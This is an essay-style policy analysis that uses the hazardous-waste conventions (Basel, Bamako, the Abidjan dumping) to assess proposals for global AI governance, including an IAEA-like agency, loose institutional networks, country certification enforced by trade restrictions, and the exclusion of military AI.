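In the 1980s disposing of toxic waste became expensive in rich countries, and some companies began shipping it to poor ones. The Basel Convention of 1989, which regulates this trade, now has about 190 parties. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Before hazardous waste leaves a country, its government must notify the importing country, or make the exporter do so, and wait for written consent. Any party can also ban imports, and the others must then stop their exporters from sending waste there.

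Two clauses connect this global minimum to stricter rules. Article 4(11) lets a party impose additional requirements to protect health and the environment, if they are consistent with the convention and other international law. Article 11 allows regional and other separate agreements on waste, even with countries outside the convention, but these must be at least as environmentally sound as the convention. For example, Germany could agree with the United States on a faster procedure for shipping used batteries, but not on one that let the importer burn them in the open.

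Many African governments thought consent was too weak, because a company could bribe an official or offer a poor country more money than it could easily refuse. In 1988 Nigeria discovered thousands of drums of Italian toxic waste in the port of Koko. In 1991 African states adopted the Bamako Convention, which took effect in 1998. It bans all imports of hazardous waste into Africa from countries outside the convention and requires its members to make such imports a crime. It also covers radioactive waste, which Basel mostly leaves to other agreements. About 30 of the African Union's 55 members have joined.

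The global rules later moved closer to the African ones. In 1995 Basel's parties adopted an amendment that bans exports of hazardous waste from the EU, other OECD members and Liechtenstein to all other countries. Bamako's supporters had wanted such a ban from the start. The amendment took effect only in 2019 and binds only countries that have accepted it. Stricter regional rules can therefore help to raise a global minimum, though in this case it took almost three decades.

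Compliance with hazardous waste rules is much harder to measure than compliance with rules on nuclear material. The Basel Convention has no inspectors and relies largely on annual reports from its parties. In many years, roughly half of them have reported late or not at all. The UN's Global E-waste Monitor estimated in 2024 that about 5 million tonnes of electronic waste had crossed borders in 2022, around two-thirds of it outside official controls. The Bamako Convention's institutions are even weaker. Its parties held their first conference in 2013, fifteen years after the convention took effect.

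### The Abidjan dumping

In 2006 the trading company Trafigura used caustic soda to clean low-quality fuel aboard a ship, the *Probo Koala*. This left toxic, foul-smelling waste. In July a company in Amsterdam began to unload the waste, had it tested and raised its disposal price about thirtyfold. Trafigura refused to pay, and the Dutch authorities let the ship take the waste back and leave.

The ship reached Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, in August. A newly licensed local company with no treatment plant took about 500 cubic metres of the waste for a small fraction of the new Amsterdam price and dumped it around the city. More than 100,000 people sought medical help. The Ivorian authorities linked at least 15 deaths to the waste, but Trafigura denies that the waste could have caused deaths or serious illness.

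Côte d'Ivoire belonged to both conventions. Bamako's ban should have kept the waste out, but nobody at the port tested it or checked whether the local company could treat it. The Dutch authorities knew much more and still let the ship go. (Lawyers disagreed about whether Basel applied, because it leaves out waste from the normal operation of ships.)

Most of the consequences came later, through courts and settlements. Trafigura paid the Ivorian government about $200 million in 2007 without admitting liability. In 2010 a Dutch court fined the company 1 million euros for illegally exporting the waste from the Netherlands and concealing how dangerous it was. In 2023 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Côte d'Ivoire had violated its people's rights, including the rights to life and health.

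Nobody knows how many other shipments the ban has prevented, so one disaster does not prove it useless. But without a laboratory to test the waste, the ban gave people in Abidjan very little protection. A strict AI law would have the same weakness in a country whose regulators could not test the software.

### Which features carry over to AI?

The clauses that connect the layers would be the easiest to copy. Article VII of the NPT and Article 4(11) of Basel serve much the same purpose as Article 22 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Basel's Article 11 would be a useful addition because it stops regional agreements from setting rules weaker than the global minimum.

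Bookkeeping can reveal the theft of 25 kg of uranium because the plant has that much less, but it cannot reveal that someone has copied an AI model, because the original is still there. Whoever has the copy can make any number of further copies at almost no cost. The suppliers of Australia's reactors can demand them back, but a developer can never be sure of recovering a model that a customer has downloaded. The developer has more control if it keeps the model on its own servers, where it can cut off access.

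The chips that train advanced models are more like uranium. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes many thousands of them. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors could count its chips and put seals on some of the equipment.

However, counting chips would not show what the chips were used for. The same data centre can train a model for drug research and one for choosing bombing targets on the same day. Inspectors would need training records, which companies and armies would want to keep secret. Once a model is trained, an army can run it on far fewer chips, so inspections of large data centres would miss many of its later uses.

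AI also has no recognised list of weapon states. The NPT could define its five nuclear-weapon states by a visible event, a nuclear explosion before a fixed date. No similar event separates countries with dangerous AI from the rest, and private companies own many of the leading models. A list would give the United States and China a privileged position. Other countries would probably repeat Japan's 1967 objection and demand something in return, such as access to the best civilian models.

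The procedure in paragraph 14 might be more useful. A government could notify an international body when it moved a listed type of civilian AI system into military use, without revealing the details, and accept the civilian rules again if the system returned to civilian use. This would fill part of the gap that the EU's military exclusion leaves. But the body could not measure how many copies the military had made, so it would depend on the government's honesty much more than the IAEA does.

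Experts disagree about how far these differences undermine proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued in a 2023 comment for Chatham House that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in a study of nuclear arms control the same year, which found that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification had been if governments prepared early enough, for instance by developing ways to check how chips are used.

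Supporters of the comparison can also point out that nuclear inspectors gained their present powers gradually. The IAEA opened in 1957, the NPT took effect in 1970, and wider inspections began only in the late 1990s, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. An AI agency could start with a modest step, such as a register of large data centres. Critics can reply that uranium enrichment stayed slow and expensive during those forty years, while the cost of training a model of a given ability has fallen quickly.

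The nuclear comparison works fairly well for training hardware but poorly for finished models. An agency modelled on nuclear inspection could therefore help detect the development of an advanced model, but not control the model's spread afterwards. Even detection would require the support of the most powerful countries. Nuclear inspection had this support because the United States and the Soviet Union, despite the Cold War, both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China may come to feel the same way about the most dangerous AI models, but so far they have agreed only to talk and to warn each other about incidents.

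## The arguments for one global body and for several

Some people have proposed a central agency for AI, similar to the one that carries out nuclear inspections. Others think a single body would be too slow or too weak, and prefer to connect existing bodies or add to them. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised because most of its rules come under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

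AI may be too varied for one institution, since software that scores loans has little in common with software that guides missiles. Cihon and colleagues reply that energy and the environment are also broad subjects, yet many governments have a ministry for each. Alternatively, a central AI body could cover only a few related issues, such as high-risk uses or computing hardware.

### Power and cost

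A central body may have more influence over governments and other organisations than several small ones. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. Without a central authority, agreements can also work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Its parties took nearly three decades to agree to phase down these gases.

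But the WTO may have been powerful mainly because the United States supported it, as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge. This objection is stronger now that the WTO's appeals body lacks judges because the United States blocked new appointments. A central AI body that the American government opposed would be similarly weakened from the start.

A single body should also be easier to take part in. A small country with three AI specialists can send all of them to one organisation, but if there are ten organisations, it will miss most of the meetings. Environmental campaigners and officials already face this problem, which lawyers call "treaty congestion".

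A single body also lowers costs for lobbyists, because a company needs to win over only one secretariat. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the World Health Organization, which critics accused of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. However, large companies can afford to lobby ten organisations, while campaign groups often cannot. Lower costs are therefore a fairly strong argument for a single body when participants have little money, even if companies can capture it more easily.

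### Speed and adaptability

Large institutions are slow to create and hard to change, and AI could change a great deal while countries negotiate one. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties, about an eighth of the earlier pace. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO.

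Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central body would be brittle. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. If a single body governed everything and failed, no other body would be in place, whereas several bodies would all have to fail at once to leave the same gap. A weak central body that survived could be even worse, because governments could cite it as a reason not to build a better one.

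Governments can reduce these problems by giving rules an expiry date, renegotiating them regularly or adding new parts one at a time. Central bodies can also start quickly. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that 52 governments negotiated the treaty behind the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in about a month in 1944. But the Soviet Union stayed away from that conference and joined ICAO only in 1970, so the negotiations were quick partly because a major power was absent.

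### Forum shopping and coordination

A single body might prevent forum shopping, but whether that is good depends on who wants to move and why. Supporters of a landmine ban made progress by leaving the UN's weapons talks in Geneva. Rich countries also moved intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most of the successful moves.

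Companies can also choose between forums. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) lists four international bodies that write AI standards, so a company can take its proposal to the one most likely to accept it. A central standards body would stop this, but it would have more trouble with a powerful government, which can refuse to take part. When Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD.

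One body should also find it easier to keep its rules consistent. Others argue that separate bodies can coordinate on their own and learn from each other's experiments. Trade history partly supports both views, because many regional and sectoral agreements eventually came together under the WTO, but this took almost half a century.

Cihon and colleagues therefore recommended watching the existing bodies before replacing them. They wanted researchers to check whether the bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to cooperate, and whether anyone fills the gaps. Expert surveys and software that compares the texts could help. This is sensible, but a government that waits for clear evidence of failure may find other countries' practices already hard to change.

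### Wide membership or strict rules

Almost every international agreement involves a trade-off between how many states join and how much it requires of them. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that President Obama could bring the United States in without the Senate's approval. President Trump later withdrew the country, leaving the other parties with the weaker agreement.

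A central body has to balance strict rules against wide membership for every topic it covers at once. With several agreements, a state that rejects limits on autonomous weapons can still accept rules on testing them. The trade-off can also become less severe over time, as the ozone and trade agreements showed by gaining members while their rules became stricter.

Layered rules offer another way around the problem. Suppose a rule's total effect is its strictness score multiplied by the share of the world's AI development it covers. A global minimum with a strictness of 2 that covers 90% of development has an effect of 1.8. If a region with 30% of development, all of it already under the minimum, adds rules with a strictness of 3, the combined effect rises to 2.7.

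| Situation | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum only | 2 × 0.90 | 1.8 |
| One strict treaty that only the region accepts | 5 × 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Global minimum plus the region's stricter rules | 1.8 + 3 × 0.30 | 2.7 |
| The same, but half the region's developers move to places under the minimum | 1.8 + 3 × 0.15 | 2.25 |
| The same, but they move to places with no rules | 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.15 | 1.95 |

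The layered system does better than either rule alone, even after half the region's developers leave. If all the developers moved to places under the minimum, the total would fall back to 1.8. If they moved to places with no rules, the region's extra strictness would do more harm than good once more than 60% had left. A minimum that covers many places therefore makes it safer for a region to be strict.

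The sum treats all AI development as equally dangerous, but the 10% outside the minimum could include the riskiest model in the world. It also assumes that protection rises in proportion to strictness. If only a test at level 5 can detect that a model helps people make biological weapons, a minimum set at level 2 does nothing about that danger, however many countries adopt it.

The scores also measure rules on paper, not their enforcement. They leave out military AI and the harm to people who lose access to useful products. On the other hand, the sum may exaggerate the effect of developers leaving. For example, a developer that leaves the EU but keeps its customers there still has to follow the AI Act.

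### From a central agency to a loose network

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal for a central agency. They called for an equivalent of the IAEA for "superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Such an agency would inspect AI projects itself and could refer violations to the UN Security Council.

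Roberts and colleagues think an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would not work. Governments disagree about what counts as AI and which harms matter most. AI also affects almost every industry, so the agency would need unprecedented powers, and AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to control it. The IAEA gained substantial powers only after governments agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone.

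The point about breadth is weaker against the 2023 proposal, which concerned only the most capable systems. Agreement about the danger may also be growing. Chesterman writes that in mid-2026, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, worries about cybersecurity were beginning to change governments' calculations. But companies' influence would be a problem for any agency that depends on their expertise.

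In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect several overlapping institutions to emerge without central direction. They think governments can make the result more coherent by concentrating on four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. A different group of states could do each job. For example, a scientific panel might include every country, while a few states with advanced AI companies worked out how to respond to a dangerous model. Governments could also start with voluntary commitments instead of waiting for treaties.

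In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick acknowledge that such a system could have gaps and duplication, and that rivals could use competing institutions against each other. To limit these problems, they want governments to agree on common principles early. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

Roberts and colleagues would put less effort into creating new institutions and more into connecting existing ones. These bodies could share information, align their goals and agree on how to settle conflicts between their rules. An expert body would give them a common set of facts. The OECD could temporarily fill this role, preferably with a mandate from the G20, which is more representative and has already delegated work on international tax to the OECD. The UN's scientific panel on AI, created after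 their paper, could now take over much of this role.

Their main precedent is climate policy, which came to rely more on cities, companies and national pledges after the Copenhagen summit failed to produce a strong treaty in 2009. They cite research that found the boldest climate pledges were also the most credible, but global carbon dioxide emissions were still higher in 2024 than in 2009. The precedent is much clearer evidence that a decentralised system can produce a lot of activity than that it can solve the problem.

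Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, are less worried about duplication. They favour a "network of networks" like the internet, in which information can take another route if one connection fails. If three organisations write guidance on testing AI models, governments can compare the results and drop the worst. A network can also act quickly. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, the G7, the American government and the first AI safety summit had all produced voluntary commitments.

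Those commitments came quickly partly because they demanded little. Kerry and colleagues also argue that the value of a network grows with roughly the square of its connection points, but so does the work of keeping it connected. Ten organisations have 45 pairs that might need to coordinate, and 20 have 190. They acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later. (Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which published the article, though Brookings says donors do not influence its findings.)

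Loose networks work best for subjects where mistakes are easy to correct, such as how companies should document their models. They work less well for a danger that a single developer could cause, because one missing member can undo everyone else's work.

### Does strategic AI fit any of these plans?

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, thinks that all these plans wrongly treat AI as one subject. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across many kinds of task.) He separates commercial systems from strategic ones, which states develop for war, intelligence and survival. Overlapping institutions can govern commercial AI because regulators, engineers and companies deal with each other regularly and share some basic aims. He argues that strategic AI "escapes regime complexity altogether" because NATO and China run opposed military programmes rather than overlapping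 institutions for a common problem. They also lack the openness and means of checking that cooperation needs.

If Max is right, connecting more institutions would improve the rules on hiring software but do nothing about the most dangerous military systems. Governments would also fight over what counts as a security matter. The United States, for example, turned an ordinary commercial product into one when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022.

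His claim is too strong, however. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they are setting up a channel for AI incidents, though these arrangements are weak. The United States and the Soviet Union built a much stronger system against the spread of nuclear weapons while they were rivals. The two kinds of AI are also not always separate, since the Pentagon used the commercially developed Claude models on classified networks.

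Later events have also weakened Max's main analogy. He relies on a 2020 study of the EU and Russia to argue that trade can continue despite a conflict over security. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU imposed sweeping sanctions and sharply cut its imports of Russian gas. Max allows for deliberate political decisions like these, but they make it risky to assume that cooperation on commercial AI would survive a serious military crisis.

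### Who has the power to build it?

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the subject in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He examines how AI changes society, how it disrupts law and how overlapping institutions affect one another. He deliberately proposes no fixed plan, because the technology and its politics may change too much.

According to Chesterman's review of the book, Maas doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, because most have both civilian and military uses. He would rather focus on what systems can do. For example, a limit on AI in nuclear command is easier to define than a limit on the kind of software used there.

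Chesterman's main criticism is that Maas neglects power. The word "we" appears more than 400 times in the book, but a small number of companies, not "we", decide when to release a new model. Chesterman gives the example of the UN's Global Digital Compact, in which governments committed themselves to laws that comply with human rights but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights.

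This is a good objection to much of the debate about centralisation, because international institutions, whether one or several, cannot control companies that their home governments do not regulate. But governments do have power over these companies. Chesterman himself points to American controls on chip exports, which have limited access to the hardware needed for advanced models. The effect of an international body would therefore depend largely on whether it gave powerful governments a reason to regulate their own companies.

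### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues designed their proposal to give governments such a reason. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that met them, but it would not normally inspect companies. A Canadian developer, for example, would deal with Canadian regulators, and the organisation would check whether Canada's laws were strict enough and whether its regulators could enforce them.

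In one version, countries would have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The threshold for models is a tenth of the one the EU uses to identify systemic risk. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies for it, but would have to impose any penalties itself.

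Leaving inspections to national regulators helps protect trade secrets. American companies would be reluctant to explain their training methods to an inspector who might pass them to China, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about the United States. However, the organisation would need some technical knowledge to set good standards. If a new method let developers train equally capable models with a tenth of the calculations, the threshold would be too high, but a government that knew of the method might prefer to keep it secret.

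Trager and colleagues leave open whether the organisation should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. Its board could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA's board does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. Other countries would also need seats, or they would have little reason to regard the standards as their own.

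The plan follows the model of three existing bodies. None can punish a country directly, but each publishes or shares findings that other governments act on.

| Body | What it examines | What can happen to a country that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO (aviation) | How a country oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft | Other countries ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (shipping) | Whether a country follows the organisation's standards | Foreign ports detain its ships or turn them away |
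| Financial Action Task Force (finance) | Laws against money laundering and how well they work | The task force puts the country on a public "grey" or "black" list |

Experience in aviation and finance shows that international regulatory systems can last and attract wide participation, but not how much they improve safety or reduce crime. Trager and colleagues report that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while the number of passengers grew many thousandfold, but better engines and radar also made flying safer. Countries' compliance with the financial task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but this does not prove that criminals launder less money.

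### How trade restrictions would enforce the standards

Certified countries would ban imports of products that use AI developed in uncertified countries. For example, a carmaker in a certified country could not sell a car in other certified countries if its driving software was developed in an uncertified one. Governments could also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified countries.

A government could even be required to adopt these restrictions in order to be certified itself. Countries that impose sanctions usually bear some of the cost, so each hopes another will act. Here the sanctions would already be in national law, so a government would have to make a special effort to avoid using them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one large market's departure could lead others to leave too.

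They think the restrictions could be compatible with trade law, which allows exceptions for health, safety and essential security. The WTO would probably weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. It would also consider whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. An exporter might suggest testing each product instead of banning everything from its country. That argument would be serious for a simple product but weaker for a model whose dangers depend on how its developer trained and protected it.

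Applying the rules would be harder than defending them in court. Officials can inspect an airliner when it lands, but people can use a model over the internet or download it. Tracing AI through supply chains would be harder still, because engineers now use it to design products and write software of almost every kind. The restrictions would probably have to cover only products in which AI plays a central role.

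The largest obstacle is the United States. In aviation, American regulators help to enforce the minimum by banning airlines whose home countries fall short of it. But the current American government rejects international control of AI and might not seek certification. Other countries would then have to choose between giving up American models and ignoring their own rule.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the system. Europe, Japan and some others could do so, but they would have much more influence over small AI exporters than over the United States. The proposal is therefore better at spreading a minimum that the leading powers already accept than at persuading those powers to accept it.

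### Does leaving out military AI defeat the proposal?

Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. Private companies develop most of the leading models, civilian regulation already has workable precedents, and arms control is slow and often fails. They also expect civilian rules to influence armies, which buy much of the same technology and could later adopt the same monitoring methods.

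Their boundary around civilian AI is unclear, however. They define civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work, but also write that the distinction depends on where people apply the technology. Under the first definition, a company's general-purpose model would remain civilian even when an army used it. Under the second, the common standards would not cover the army's use. The first is better for safety because it keeps the training of most leading models under those standards.

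A government could still avoid the licensing rules by moving its best laboratory into the defence ministry, where it could train models without a licence while the government kept its certification. Other countries might never find out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its comparison partly because governments often do not publish their defence rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules are secret or do not exist.

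Including military AI would probably make the proposal fail sooner, because very few states would join a certification system that required the American and Chinese militaries to open their laboratories. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, for example, but it already had nuclear ones.

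Emery-Xu and colleagues consider four alternatives to certification for governing military AI: stopping its spread while agreeing on how to use it, monitoring its development closely, giving one international organisation a monopoly, or accepting one state's dominance. Each either is much more intrusive than certification or leaves the leading powers free to develop what they want. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to tell which international approach is most feasible.

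Aviation suggests that a civilian system can work without covering military uses. The 1944 Chicago Convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, yet it has helped to make passenger flights safer for eight decades. The comparison works for ordinary AI products, such as medical software, whose safety does not depend on what an army builds. It is weaker for the most capable models, because thieves could copy a dangerous military model and use it anywhere, while a faulty military aircraft endangers the people near it.

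Leaving out military AI therefore defeats the proposal only if the proposal is meant to control all of the most dangerous AI. In that case, certification would have to impose at least some duties on armed forces. The aviation treaty imposes a modest duty by requiring governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their military aircraft. A certified country could similarly promise to protect its military models against theft and to warn others if one escaped, without letting foreign inspectors see them.
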